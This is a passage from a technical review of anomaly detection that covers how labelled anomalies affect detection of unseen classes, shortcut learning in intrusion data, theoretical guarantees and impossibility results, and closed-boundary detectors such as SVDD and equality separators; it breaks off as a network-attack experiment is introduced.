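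One of Ye and colleagues' three data sets was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The normal class was 6,000 pictures of tops, and the labelled anomalies were 600 pictures from another class. They set each detector's threshold so that 5% of tops would raise an alarm, then measured the detection rate for every other class. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with Deep SVDD in the first column of figures and Deep SAD in the rest.

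| Class to detect | No labelled anomalies | Labelled shirts | Labelled sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
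| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

When shirts, which look much like tops, were the labelled anomalies, the detection rate rose from 13% to 90% for pullovers but fell from 92% to 29% for boots. The average over the eight unseen classes barely changed, from 38% to 40%, so a developer who checked only the average would have thought the labels made little difference.

Sneakers look very different from tops. Labelling sneakers as anomalies greatly improved the detection of sandals and bags, barely helped with coats, pullovers and dresses, and did no noticeable harm. Labelling a mixture of shirts and sneakers gave most of the benefits of both, but detection of trousers fell to 5%.

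The same pattern appeared in recordings of mobile phone frequencies, where the anomalies were unauthorised transmissions. Deep SVDD detected about 99% of wideband attacks but almost no narrowband ones. After training with one type of narrowband attack, Deep SAD detected at least 93% of both narrowband types, but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband types. Training with a wideband attack instead did not lower detection rates, but the narrowband attacks still went almost undetected.

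Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because labelled anomalies close to the normal class force larger changes in the score. The fixed false alarm rate may add to the effect. To separate shirts from tops, the network has to magnify small differences between them, which increases the scores of the tops that most resemble shirts and so raises the threshold. A boot has none of those shirt-like details, so its score may fall below the new threshold. The experiments don't test this mechanism directly.

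Similarity to the labelled anomalies only roughly predicts which other classes will become easier to detect. When Ye and colleagues measured similarity by comparing pixels, dresses and bags were equally far from shirts. But training on labelled shirts improved detection of dresses and worsened detection of bags.

The closest recent test is a benchmark by Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*. They split the anomaly classes in tables of numerical data into known and unknown, according to their distance from the centre of the normal data, then raised the share of unknown classes among the test anomalies step by step.

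In one setting, the known anomalies were far from the normal data and the unknown ones were close to it. Methods designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies had the highest average precision when every test anomaly was of a known kind. When a moderate share of the test anomalies were of new kinds, these methods did worse than ordinary classifiers built from decision trees. Yao and colleagues also mapped the scores of one specialised method, DevNet, on data about metal nuts. The high scores were concentrated tightly around the known anomalies, and unknown anomalies scored close to zero.

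This comparison is between different methods rather than the same method with and without labels, so it doesn't replicate Ye and colleagues' experiment. It does fit their result for sneakers, where labels for an obvious anomaly didn't help detect the subtle ones. In practice, most available labels may be for obvious anomalies. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that records of past machine failures contain too many severe, easily identified faults and often leave out slow or subtle ones.

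In the benchmark, tree-based two-class classifiers remained competitive even when most test anomalies were new, which limits what one can conclude from the theory. Training does not force a classifier to label regions with no training data correctly, but some algorithms do so more often than others. Methods that model only the normal data performed more steadily as the share of new anomalies grew, but usually no better than simple detectors trained without labels.

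### Shortcut learning

A detector can also fail because it relies on the wrong features. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of encrypted network traffic, describes shortcut learning, in which a model uses a correlation that holds in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Suppose someone trains a drone detector on pictures of drones against the sky and birds in trees. The detector can separate the two classes perfectly by checking for leaves. It may then mistake a crane for a drone because there is sky behind it.

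Two-class training encourages shortcuts because a classifier can use any difference between the classes, and the easiest one is often trivial. With fake images, spotting one generator's traces is easier than learning all the ways a photograph can look real. File formats can also reveal which images are fake, so *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020) first reduced the formatting differences between its real and fake images. Other shortcuts rely on differences too faint for people to notice, which matters for adversarial perturbations.

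Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found two obvious shortcuts in a data set of 3.6 million flows from a test network of internet-connected devices. Excluding one category of attack, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine, so its address was nearly enough to identify an attack. The researchers who recorded the data had also run each category of attack in a separate period, so the time of a flow was another strong clue.

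Roy and Minu trained classifiers with and without these clues and tested them on recordings they had held back. One attack in the data is ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another device on the local network to intercept its traffic. A classifier built from decision trees caught 36% of the ARP spoofing flows when it used only their behaviour, such as their size, duration and timing, and 99.5% when it also used timestamps. The timestamps helped only because the held-back recordings came from the same periods as the training data, which would not be true of an attack next month.

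The classifiers did worst on DNS beaconing, in which an infected device contacts its controller through small, ordinary-looking requests for web addresses. Three of the four types of classifier caught 28% of these flows when given all features except timestamps, and none of them caught any when given only behavioural features.

Roy and Minu conclude that the classifiers had memorised the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the comparison removes port numbers and protocol details along with the addresses, so it doesn't show which mattered. In the overall results, removing the addresses alone made almost no difference.

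The tests used the same categories of attack as the training data, so they don't directly measure how well the detector recognises unseen classes. But even a familiar kind of attack would lack both clues if it came from another machine in another month. Collecting more flows from the same machine would only increase the detector's reliance on these clues.

### When known anomalies help

Labelled anomalies are still worth keeping, because they can help a detector catch new kinds that differ from normal data in the same direction as the known ones. In the one-feature example, the boundary is already in the right place for a new kind of anomaly that followed N(5, 1). The two-class classifier would catch 99.9% of these, more than it catches of the known kind. Training on labelled shirts similarly improved detection of pullovers and coats.

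Some attacks share features because of what they are meant to do. An attacker who floods a server has to send a lot of traffic, whichever machine it comes from. Roy and Minu's tree-based and neural-network classifiers caught more than 99.8% of such floods from behaviour alone. Bagirov and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of anomalies improved one-class detectors.

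Image generators share weaknesses too. *What makes fake images detectable?* reports that training a detector on one generator's fakes can help it identify another's, because both generators make similar local mistakes. The researchers then succeeded in adjusting a generator to fool their detector. The adjusted generator's fakes still had detectable mistakes in certain patches, but the defenders needed to train a new classifier on examples of those fakes to find them.

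## What can be guaranteed about anomalies nobody has seen

A detector may catch an unseen anomaly class because that class happens to resemble a known one. Developers can guarantee a minimum detection rate for every new class only if they assume something about those classes. Existing guarantees differ mainly in these assumptions.

### Two limits on every detector

Every usable detector accepts some region of feature space as normal. If a new anomaly class lies entirely inside that region, the detector flags none of its members, no matter how it was trained or how much data it was trained on. A detector can rule this out only by flagging everything, including all normal items.

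A class that only partly overlaps with normal data is also hard to catch. Write P for the normal distribution and Q for the distribution of the new anomalies. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same region B:

TV(P, Q) = max over B of | Q(B) − P(B) |

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Now let A be the region that the detector flags. Its detection rate is Q(A) and its false alarm rate is P(A). Since A is one of the regions B, the difference Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed the distance, so

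detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

If the total variation distance between the normal and anomalous distributions is 0.2, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch at most 21% of the anomalies. To catch 95% of them, a detector would have to flag at least 75% of normal items.

In the earlier one-feature example, the normal data follow N(0, 1) and the known anomalies follow N(4, 1). The distance between these distributions is 0.954, and the two-class classifier reaches the limit, with 97.7% detection and 2.3% false alarms. For new anomalies that follow N(1, 1), the distance from the normal data is only 0.383. At 1% false alarms, the limit is then 39%, but the best detector catches only 9%, so the limit can be far above what any detector achieves.

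More training data or a larger network cannot change the distance, so only new features can raise the limit.

### The smallest region that holds the normal data

A developer who knows nothing about the new anomalies still has to choose which region to accept as normal. A common choice is the density level set, which contains every point where the density of normal data exceeds a cut-off. The developer sets the cut-off so that the region holds a chosen share of normal data, say 95%.

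A density level set has the smallest volume of any region that holds the same share of normal data. Any other region that holds 95% must include some points of low density and leave out some of higher density. Swapping them keeps the share at 95% but takes up less space. For N(0, 1), the level set runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and has length 3.92. The interval from −1.75 to 2.33 also holds 95% of the data but has length 4.08. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) points out that a developer needs only this one region, so estimating the entire density is more work than the task requires.

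The smallest region is the best choice if anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere. If they are uniform between −10 and 10, the detector misses the share that falls in the accepted interval, which is 3.92/20, or 19.6%, for the level set and 20.4% for the other interval. Several standard one-class methods make this uniform assumption without stating it, according to Ruff and colleagues. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) recast the search for level sets as a two-class problem, which lets developers use ordinary classification methods.

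A different assumption about anomalies gives a different region. The two-class classifier, for example, compares the normal density with the density of the known anomalies, which gives its one-sided region. If the anomalous density is constant, the same comparison gives the level set. The level set therefore also rests on an assumption about anomalies, though a less specific one.

The uniform assumption can fail badly when there are many features. Suppose normal items have 100 independent features that each follow N(0, 1), and anomalies have the same means but half the standard deviation. The two classes hardly overlap, because normal items lie about 10 units from the centre and anomalies about 5. But the density of normal items is highest at the centre, so the level set accepts practically all the anomalies.

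*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) gives a general condition for this reversal. The average log-density of normal items minus that of anomalies is

D(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If the anomalies are much less spread out than the normal data and not too far from it, the result is negative, and the anomalies look more normal than the normal items. In the example, the result is −0.375 per feature, or −37.5 for all 100. As the paper's title indicates, such reversals are rare in ordinary tables of data.

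Clustered anomalies cause a related problem when they get into unlabelled training data. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that the cluster forms a region of high density, which a density-based detector may accept as normal.

The level set also depends on how the developer represents the features. Suppose the durations of normal flows, in seconds, have the density e^(−t). A level set that holds 95% of them accepts every flow shorter than 3.0 seconds. If the developer records the logarithm of the duration instead, the density becomes t · e^(−t), which is low for very short flows. The new level set accepts only flows lasting between about 0.04 and 4.8 seconds.

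A density-based detector that measures flow duration in seconds passes a flow of 0.01 seconds and flags one of 4 seconds, while a detector that uses log-seconds does the opposite. Both use the same information and have the same false alarm rate. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that this happens even when the developer knows the density perfectly. The first detector assumes that anomalies are uniform in seconds and the second that they are uniform in log-seconds, so choosing the features also means choosing an assumption about anomalies.

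### A game against an adversary

El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2006), in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, dropped the uniform assumption and let an adversary choose the anomalies. The other player, the learner, knows the normal distribution P exactly, as if they had unlimited normal data. There are N possible items, with normal probabilities p₁ to p_N. The learner chooses a probability r(i) of flagging each item i and must keep the false alarm rate at or below a limit δ:

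p₁ · r(1) + … + p_N · r(N) ≤ δ

The adversary knows P and r. They choose the anomalous distribution, with probabilities q₁ to q_N, to make the detection rate as low as possible:

q₁ · r(1) + … + q_N · r(N)

An unrestricted adversary sends only the item that the learner flags least often. A deterministic learner always accepts at least one item, so its detection rate is zero. A randomised learner can catch a share δ of the anomalies by ignoring the data and flagging each item at random with probability δ. No learner can do better, because the smallest flagging probability r(i) can't exceed the average of the r(i) under P, which is at most δ.

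The game therefore has content only if the adversary has to stay some distance from the normal distribution. El-Yaniv and Nisenson require

D(Q‖P) = q₁ · log₂(q₁/p₁) + … + q_N · log₂(q_N/p_N) ≥ Λ

The order of P and Q matters because an adversary could satisfy a rule based on D(P‖Q) by making one normal item almost impossible under Q, and otherwise play as before. The minimum Λ must also be large enough. An adversary who sends only one item, with normal probability p, has a divergence of log₂(1/p), so if every item has a probability of at most 2^(−Λ), the adversary can still choose any item.

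Randomness can help the learner. Suppose normal traffic is 80% web browsing, 10% file transfers and 10% remote logins. The learner may flag up to 10% of it, and the minimum divergence Λ is 1. A deterministic learner can flag all file transfers or all logins, but not both. If it flags file transfers, the adversary can meet the minimum divergence by using logins for 56% of the attacks and browsing for the rest, and the learner catches nothing.

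If the learner instead flags a random half of the file transfers and a random half of the logins, the false alarm rate is still 10%. The adversary's best response is to use one of the two rare kinds for 56% of the attacks, and the learner catches half of those, or 28% of all attacks. But that figure is an average over single attempts, and an attacker who can keep retrying will eventually succeed unless an early alarm leads the security team to block them.

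El-Yaniv and Nisenson also examined when a deterministic learner should flag the rarest items first, as a level-set detector does. Flagging the rarest first isn't always best. Suppose three items have normal probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, and the false alarm limit is 10%. The learner can flag either of the two rarer items but not both. If the only possible attack distribution is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, flagging the second item catches 2% of attacks, while flagging the rarest catches 1%.

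Flagging the rarest items is the best deterministic strategy if the adversary has enough freedom. Roughly, this means that an adversary who can favour a common item over a rarer one can also do the reverse, and can exchange equally common items. The minimum-divergence rule allows both. El-Yaniv and Nisenson compared the best deterministic and randomised strategies on randomly generated distributions over 50 items, with a false alarm limit of 5%. Both strategies did badly when Λ was small and well when it was large. For values in between, the randomised strategy missed clearly fewer anomalies than the deterministic one.

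Deployed detectors don't meet the conditions of this game. Their developers have to estimate P, the distribution of normal data, and nothing forces a real attacker to keep a minimum divergence from it. The detectors also usually apply a fixed threshold with no randomness. The results are more useful as upper limits, because a learner with a finite sample can't guarantee more than one that knows P exactly. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010), a longer treatment, covers finite samples of continuous data and gives an algorithm that approaches the low-density rule as the sample grows.

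### Learning from normal data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated whether collecting more normal data eventually leads to the best possible detector. The problem they studied also includes sorting normal items into classes, but with only one normal class it is the same as anomaly detection.

One definition of learnability uses a family of possible situations, each pairing a normal distribution with an anomalous one. The algorithm receives only normal data. Detection is learnable for that family if, as the training data grows, the algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk that its type of model can reach, at one common rate for every situation.

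Overlap between the classes usually makes this impossible. If a share π of the items are anomalies, the risk of a detector h is

R_π(h) = (1 − π) · (false alarm rate of h) + π · (miss rate of h)

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if the lowest possible R_π equals the same weighted sum of the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, each minimised separately. That sum is zero, because accepting everything avoids all false alarms and flagging everything avoids all misses. The condition fails when the classes overlap, since no single detector can then bring both rates to zero. For example, with N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) in equal shares, the lowest possible risk is 31%.

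The best boundary depends on how common anomalies are, and normal training data contain no information about that. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for the AUROC, which does not depend on how common anomalies are. Two new anomaly classes can overlap with different parts of the normal data, so there may be no single ranking of items that is best for both.

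These impossibility theorems show only that no method is guaranteed to approach the best detector's performance in every situation. A particular detector may still catch most anomalies in a particular network.

Guarantees can fail even when the classes don't overlap. Fang and colleagues show that an ordinary neural network can learn to detect every non-overlapping anomaly class only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital data satisfy this condition, but there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and no developer could collect more than a tiny fraction of them.

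*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can vary between situations. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between normal items and anomalies doesn't guarantee that a detector can be learned. Suppose normal items can take any value from 0 to 1 except one, and all anomalies have that one value. Any finite sample leaves infinitely many values unobserved, and the developer can't tell which of them belongs to the anomalies. The paper uses detectors that accept every number except one to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that simple enough models would be learnable whenever a perfect detector existed.

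They then worked out which further assumptions help:

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Can risk approach zero with enough normal data? | Can developers fix the sample size in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not in general | No |
| A gap of known width between the classes | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| Either class has a density that changes only gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum width |
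| The normal region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) | Not in general with two or more features | No |
| The normal region is convex and the normal data have a density | Yes | Not in general with two or more features |

A guarantee is easiest to picture when every anomaly is more than a distance τ from all normal data. The developer can then draw a ball of radius τ around each normal training item and accept whatever falls inside a ball. This detector never misses an anomaly, and its false alarms disappear as the balls fill the normal region.

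Filling the region may take an enormous amount of data, however. Suppose normal data are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. With two features, covering 99% of the cube with balls of radius τ takes at least 32 training items. With 20 features, it takes at least about 4 × 10²¹. Real data often occupy a much thinner region, which reduces the number, but the developer would have to know that their own data do so to rely on the guarantee.

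Developers also rarely know how wide the gap is, or whether there is one. Fang and colleagues consider a gap plausible when the anomalous images differ from the normal ones in both subject and style. When only the subject differs, the gap depends on the features. Ruff and colleagues point out that, pixel by pixel, a dog can resemble a particular cat more closely than some cats resemble each other. In network security, an intruder who imitates an employee is trying to close the gap.

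Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. These views are compatible, but favourable properties would support a guarantee for a new class of anomaly only if a developer could check them in advance.

### A guarantee that uses unlabelled data

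Another approach is to collect unlabelled data that already contain the new anomalies. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, give the example of scientists identifying insects in freshwater samples. The scientists have a clean set of known species and an unlabelled set that includes some new ones, and they can estimate what share of the second set is new.

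The method starts from any detector that gives each item a score. Let F(s) be the share of items with a score of at most s. If a share π of the unlabelled set is anomalous, then

F_mixed(s) = (1 − π) · F_normal(s) + π · F_anomalous(s)

Both F_mixed and F_normal can be measured, so the equation yields the unknown score distribution of the anomalies:

F_anomalous(s) = [ F_mixed(s) − (1 − π) · F_normal(s) ] / π

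Suppose π is 0.1, and 97% of clean items and 87.8% of unlabelled items score at or below some threshold. Then F_anomalous is (0.878 − 0.9 × 0.97)/0.1, or 0.05. Without using any labelled anomalies, we can therefore calculate that this threshold catches 95% of the new anomalies with a false alarm rate of 3%.

With finite samples, the detection rate may fall short of its target. Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most ε, except with probability η, if the clean set and the unlabelled set each contain n items, where

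n > ½ · ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − η)) ) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

Suppose the shortfall must be at most five percentage points with 95% confidence. Each set then needs about 315,000 items if 10% of the unlabelled data are anomalous, and about 35 million if 1% are. In the earlier network example, 100 of every 1,000,000 events are attacks. At that rate, each set would need about 350 billion events by the formula, or more than 900 years of traffic.

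Liu and colleagues found that the formula overestimates how much data the method needs, but rare anomalies were still hard to detect. In simulations with 1% anomalies and a target detection rate of 98%, the method detected an average of 71% of anomalies with 100 items in each set and 93% with 10,000.

The guarantee covers missed anomalies but not false alarms. If the scores separate the classes poorly, the method reaches its target by flagging many normal items. On six standard data sets, false alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% when the target was to detect 95% of anomalies. If a developer knows only an upper bound on π, the guarantee still holds as long as anomalies tend to score higher than normal items. But overestimating π by one percentage point or less raised false alarm rates by 1 to 34 points.

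The theorem also assumes that future anomalies come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled set. This is reasonable for a survey of one river, where the new species are already in the water. It fails as soon as another new class appears, so the guarantee covers new classes only if they are already present in the unlabelled data. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the assumption is unsuitable for adversarial settings.

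A guarantee also requires the normal class to stay the same. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit for detectors that must work without labels when the normal class may have shifted. Suppose a detector flags the top 5% of normal scores. In one case, 10% of incoming items are anomalies, and their scores are distributed exactly like that top 5%. In another, there are no anomalies, but the normal class has shifted so that more normal items score highly. The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases, with 14.5% of items above the threshold.

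In the world without anomalies, keeping false alarms at 5% means flagging only 5 of every 14.5 high-scoring items. Since the detector can't tell the worlds apart, it has to do the same when anomalies are present, and then it catches only 34% of them. In general, for a false alarm limit δ, the largest share it can guarantee to catch is

δ / (π + δ · (1 − π))

If the normal class were known to be unchanged, a detector could catch every one of these anomalies by flagging all the high-scoring items. An analyst could also tell the two worlds apart by labelling only a few dozen high-scoring items, because about 69% of such items are anomalies in one world and none are in the other.

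## Drawing a closed boundary around normal data

A developer who has no examples of the new anomalies, labelled or unlabelled, can still limit what the detector accepts as normal. A detector with a closed decision region labels data normal inside a bounded region and anomalous everywhere else, so it flags new anomalies unless they fall inside that region. Some methods draw the boundary from normal data alone. Others also use known anomalies, which can make the boundary better or worse.

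### Fitting a ball to the normal data

The simplest closed region is a ball. Ruff and colleagues introduce one-class methods with support vector data description (SVDD), which looks for a small ball that holds most of the training data. For a ball with centre c and radius R, the method minimises

R² + (1 / νn) · (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the n training items. The number ξᵢ is zero for an item inside the ball and grows as the item lies further outside. The first term therefore keeps the ball small, and the second makes it costly to leave items out. The developer chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, to set the balance.

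ν limits the share of training items outside the ball. Suppose there are 1,000 normal flows and ν is 0.05, so νn is 50. Raising R² by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, and each flow outside the ball reduces the second term by one fiftieth of that amount. Enlarging the ball therefore lowers the total as long as more than 50 flows are outside, so the final ball leaves out at most 5% of the training flows. The false alarm rate on new traffic should then be close to 5% or lower, if the normal class stays the same and the training set is large enough.

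Ruff and colleagues point out that a low false alarm rate is easy to achieve, because a huge ball holds every normal item. Keeping the ball small enough to exclude anomalies is harder. A single ball is often a poor fit. If normal traffic consists of short web requests and huge nightly backups, for example, a ball around both also accepts everything in between.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) can follow the shape of the data more closely. In its most common form, it gives x the score

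g(x) = α₁ · exp(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + αₙ · exp(−γ‖x − xₙ‖²)

and accepts x if the score is high enough. Each training item contributes a bump centred on itself, and training sets the weights α₁ to αₙ, many of them to zero. With γ = 1, an item at distance 1 contributes 0.37 times its weight, and one at distance 3 contributes about 0.0001 times its weight. Far from all the training data, every term is close to zero, so the accepted region is always closed.

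The developer still has to choose γ. If it is very large, the region shrinks to small islands around the training items, and new normal items set off alarms. If it is very small, the islands merge into one broad region that can include anomalies. With only normal data, the developer can measure how many false alarms each choice causes, but not how many anomalies it misses.

### Learning the features as well

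Distances between raw features mean little for some data. Two photographs of the same bottle can differ in almost every pixel if the lighting changes. Deep SVDD therefore trains a neural network φ to map normal items to new features close to a central point c, and its score is the squared distance from c:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The detector accepts items whose new features fall inside a ball around c. Although this ball has a closed boundary, the set of original inputs that the network maps into it may not. If the network learns to use only a flow's duration and ignore its byte count, the detector accepts every flow of ordinary duration, even one that carries a company's entire customer database. Ruff and colleagues warn that the compression in deep networks can create such "blind spots". In the extreme case, the network maps every input to c, which makes all the training distances zero and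 the detector useless.

Because Deep SAD also pushes labelled anomalies away from c, its network can no longer send everything to the same point. It also has to keep any feature needed to distinguish the known anomalies from normal data. If one of them is a large upload, training encourages the network to use the number of bytes.

The labels can also make detection worse, because training on them changes the network. In Ye and colleagues' clothing experiments, labelling shirts as anomalies made Deep SAD much worse than Deep SVDD at detecting boots. Both detectors treated a picture as normal if its features fell inside a closed ball, but the labels had changed which pictures fell inside it.

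### Combining one-class and two-class scores

Biggio and colleagues trained two-class and one-class classifiers separately and combined only their scores. In their one-and-a-half-class system, a two-class classifier compares an email with both legitimate email and known spam. A one-class classifier fitted to legitimate email measures how typical the message is of that class, and another does the same for spam. A further one-class classifier, fitted only to legitimate email, combines the three scores.

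The combiner learns which sets of three scores legitimate emails usually get. The two-class classifier may give a harmless score to a message unlike anything in the training data. But the classifier fitted to legitimate email will score that message as very untypical, and legitimate emails rarely get such a score, so the combiner can flag it. The system can therefore use the labelled spam without accepting everything on the legitimate side of the two-class boundary.

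The researchers tested the system on spam and on malicious PDF files, using support vector machines throughout. The spam test used 5,000 emails described by the presence or absence of 500 words. The PDF test used 2,000 files described by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. In both tests, simulated attackers changed known malicious items step by step in whatever way most improved their score. They could change any word in a spam email, but they could only add keywords to a PDF, because removing parts of a file can break it.

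Some of these attackers knew everything about the detector. Others had a data set one fifth the size of the defender's, labelled it by querying the detector, and used it to train a copy of the detector, which they then attacked. Biggio and colleagues measured the average detection rate at false alarm rates below 1%.

Without an attack, the combined system and the two-class classifier both detected spam very well, at about the same rate. The one-class classifiers did very badly, because it is hard to enclose normal email tightly in 500 dimensions while keeping false alarms very low. As attackers changed more words, the two-class classifier's detection rate dropped sharply and the combined system's fell more slowly.

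For PDFs, the combined system did slightly worse than the two-class classifier when there was no attack, but much better under attack. The one-class classifiers also overtook the two-class classifier once attackers could add enough keywords. The ranking was the same whether or not the attackers knew the whole detector.

These results are good evidence that enclosing normal data makes evasion harder. They are weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of anomaly, because every attack began as a known kind of spam or malware and could change only a limited number of features.

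### Putting normal data on a hyperplane

Lau, Seck and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection*, changed the classifier itself. An ordinary linear classifier computes w · x + b and labels x according to the sign of the result. The points where the result is zero form a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. The classifier thus divides the space into two half-spaces, one for each class. Lau and colleagues instead label x normal if it lies close to the hyperplane:

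−ε ≤ w · x + b ≤ ε

They call this rule equality separation. It accepts items within a strip around the hyperplane and classifies items on either side of the strip as anomalous. In the earlier one-feature example, the two-class classifier missed new anomalies because they were on the opposite side of the normal data from the known ones. A narrow enough strip around the normal data would leave both kinds outside it.

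The rule also solves XOR ("exclusive or"), a textbook problem in which the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to one class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the other. No straight line has one class on each side. But the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 passes through both points of the first class and neither point of the second, so an equality separator classifies all four correctly.

The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way. With n features, it is n + 1 for half-spaces and 2n + 1 for equality separators whose strip has no width. With two features, an equality separator can label five suitably placed points in every possible way, because the smaller class has at most two points and a line can pass through any two.

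That argument holds only if either class can be put on the line. In anomaly detection, Lau and colleagues always put the normal class there, which reduces the VC dimension to n + 1. By this measure, an equality separator in a detector is therefore no more flexible than a half-space, and its advantage comes from a different assumption about where anomalies lie.

To use the rule in a neural network, Lau and colleagues replace the sharp edges of the strip with a smooth "bump activation":

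B(z) = exp(−z² / 2σ²), where z = w · x + b

The output is 1 on the hyperplane and falls towards 0 on both sides. A network can have bumps in its hidden layers, at its output or both, and ordinary gradient-based training can adjust all the weights.

The width σ matters because training relies on the slope of the bump. At z = 5, the slope is about 0.04 if σ is 10 but practically zero if σ is 0.5. So with squared error as the loss, a normal item that starts far from a narrow strip has almost no influence on the weights. In a simple test with two well-separated, bell-shaped classes, average precision was 0.96 for σ = 0.1 and 1.00 for widths of 0.5 or more, the same as for an ordinary support vector machine.

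Lau and colleagues also tested data that suit the method perfectly, with normal items on a random hyperplane and anomalies spread throughout the space. Average precision was at least 0.97 for 5 to 35 features, even with added noise, but chance was 0.90, which makes the result less impressive.

### Closing numbers

One strip is not a closed region, since it extends forever along the hyperplane. Several strips can enclose a region together if the detector accepts only items that lie in all of them. Lau and colleagues define the closing number of a type of classifier as the smallest number of classifiers whose shared accepted region can have a volume that is finite and greater than zero. They compare half-spaces and equality separators with radial units, which accept a ball around a point:

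| Type of unit | What one unit accepts | Closing number with n features | Closed region with two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | A ball around a point | 1 | Circle |
| Equality separator | A strip around a hyperplane | n | Parallelogram |
| Half-space | One side of a hyperplane | n + 1 | Triangle |

With three features, two crossing strips overlap in an infinitely long bar, which a third strip can cut off at both ends. With n features and fewer than n strips, at least one direction runs parallel to every strip, so an item can move along it forever without leaving the shared region. With n strips, this is possible only if their weight vectors are linearly dependent, as when two strips are parallel. If the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of this is zero.

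If each unit defines a half-space, enclosing a bounded region in a space of n features takes at least n + 1 units, and their directions have to close the region on every side. If n + 1 half-spaces all contain the normal data but have completely random directions, the probability that they enclose a bounded region is 1/2ⁿ, which is one in four with two features and one in 1,024 with ten. Training doesn't choose directions at random, but it isn't guaranteed to choose ones that close the region.

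A closing number establishes that a region can be finite, but the region may still be large. Two strips, each one unit wide, enclose a square of area 1 if they cross at a right angle. If they cross at an angle of one degree, they enclose a region about 115 units long with an area of 57, and much of it may contain no normal data.

The theorem also applies to classifiers that must all agree, whereas a network's output unit usually adds up weighted signals from the previous layer. If the output unit accepts items in any one of the strips, the region is open however many strips there are. If a layer has fewer units than the closing number, the region stays open even if all the units must agree. Lau and colleagues recommend the closing number as a guide to how many units each layer needs.

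### A circle with anomalies inside it

The researchers first tested whole networks on artificial data with two features. The normal items lay on a circle of radius 1. The training anomalies lay on a circle of radius 2, and the test anomalies on a circle of radius 0.5, inside the normal data.

A closed region is not enough to solve this problem, because it can also contain the test anomalies, which lie closer to the centre than the normal data. A classifier that accepts everything within 1.5 units of the centre makes no training errors but accepts every test anomaly. The detector has to accept only a ring around the centre. If the network computes the squared distance from the centre, x₁² + x₂², normal items have the value 1, training anomalies 4 and test anomalies 0.25. An equality separator that accepts values within 0.5 of 1 flags both kinds of anomaly, while a half-space that accepts every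 value below 2.5 misses all the test anomalies.

Lau and colleagues trained each type of network 20 times on 100 items, three quarters of them normal. Each network had two hidden layers of five units. Average precision was 0.62 for a network with a half-space output and ordinary hidden units, below the chance level of 0.75. It rose to 0.83 with an equality separator at the output, to 0.99 with bumps in the hidden layers as well, and to 1.00 when radial hidden units replaced the bumps. A radial output with ordinary hidden units scored 0.97.

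Average precision measures only how well a detector ranks the items. In about half of the networks with an equality separator and radial hidden units, the test anomalies were more than eight times as far from the hyperplane as normal items. Even in these networks, the output for the new anomalies was generally above 0.5, so a detector with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have classified them as normal. A developer would have to set a higher cut-off, and could do so using normal data alone because normal items lay so close to the hyperplane.

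### New kinds of network attack

A more realistic test used NSL-KDD, a public collection of network traffic. The training data contained normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a computer so its users can't reach it. The test data added three classes of attack that weren't in the training data: probes, which scan a network for weaknesses; privilege escalation, in which a user gains rights they shouldn't have; and remote access attacks, which break into a computer from outside.

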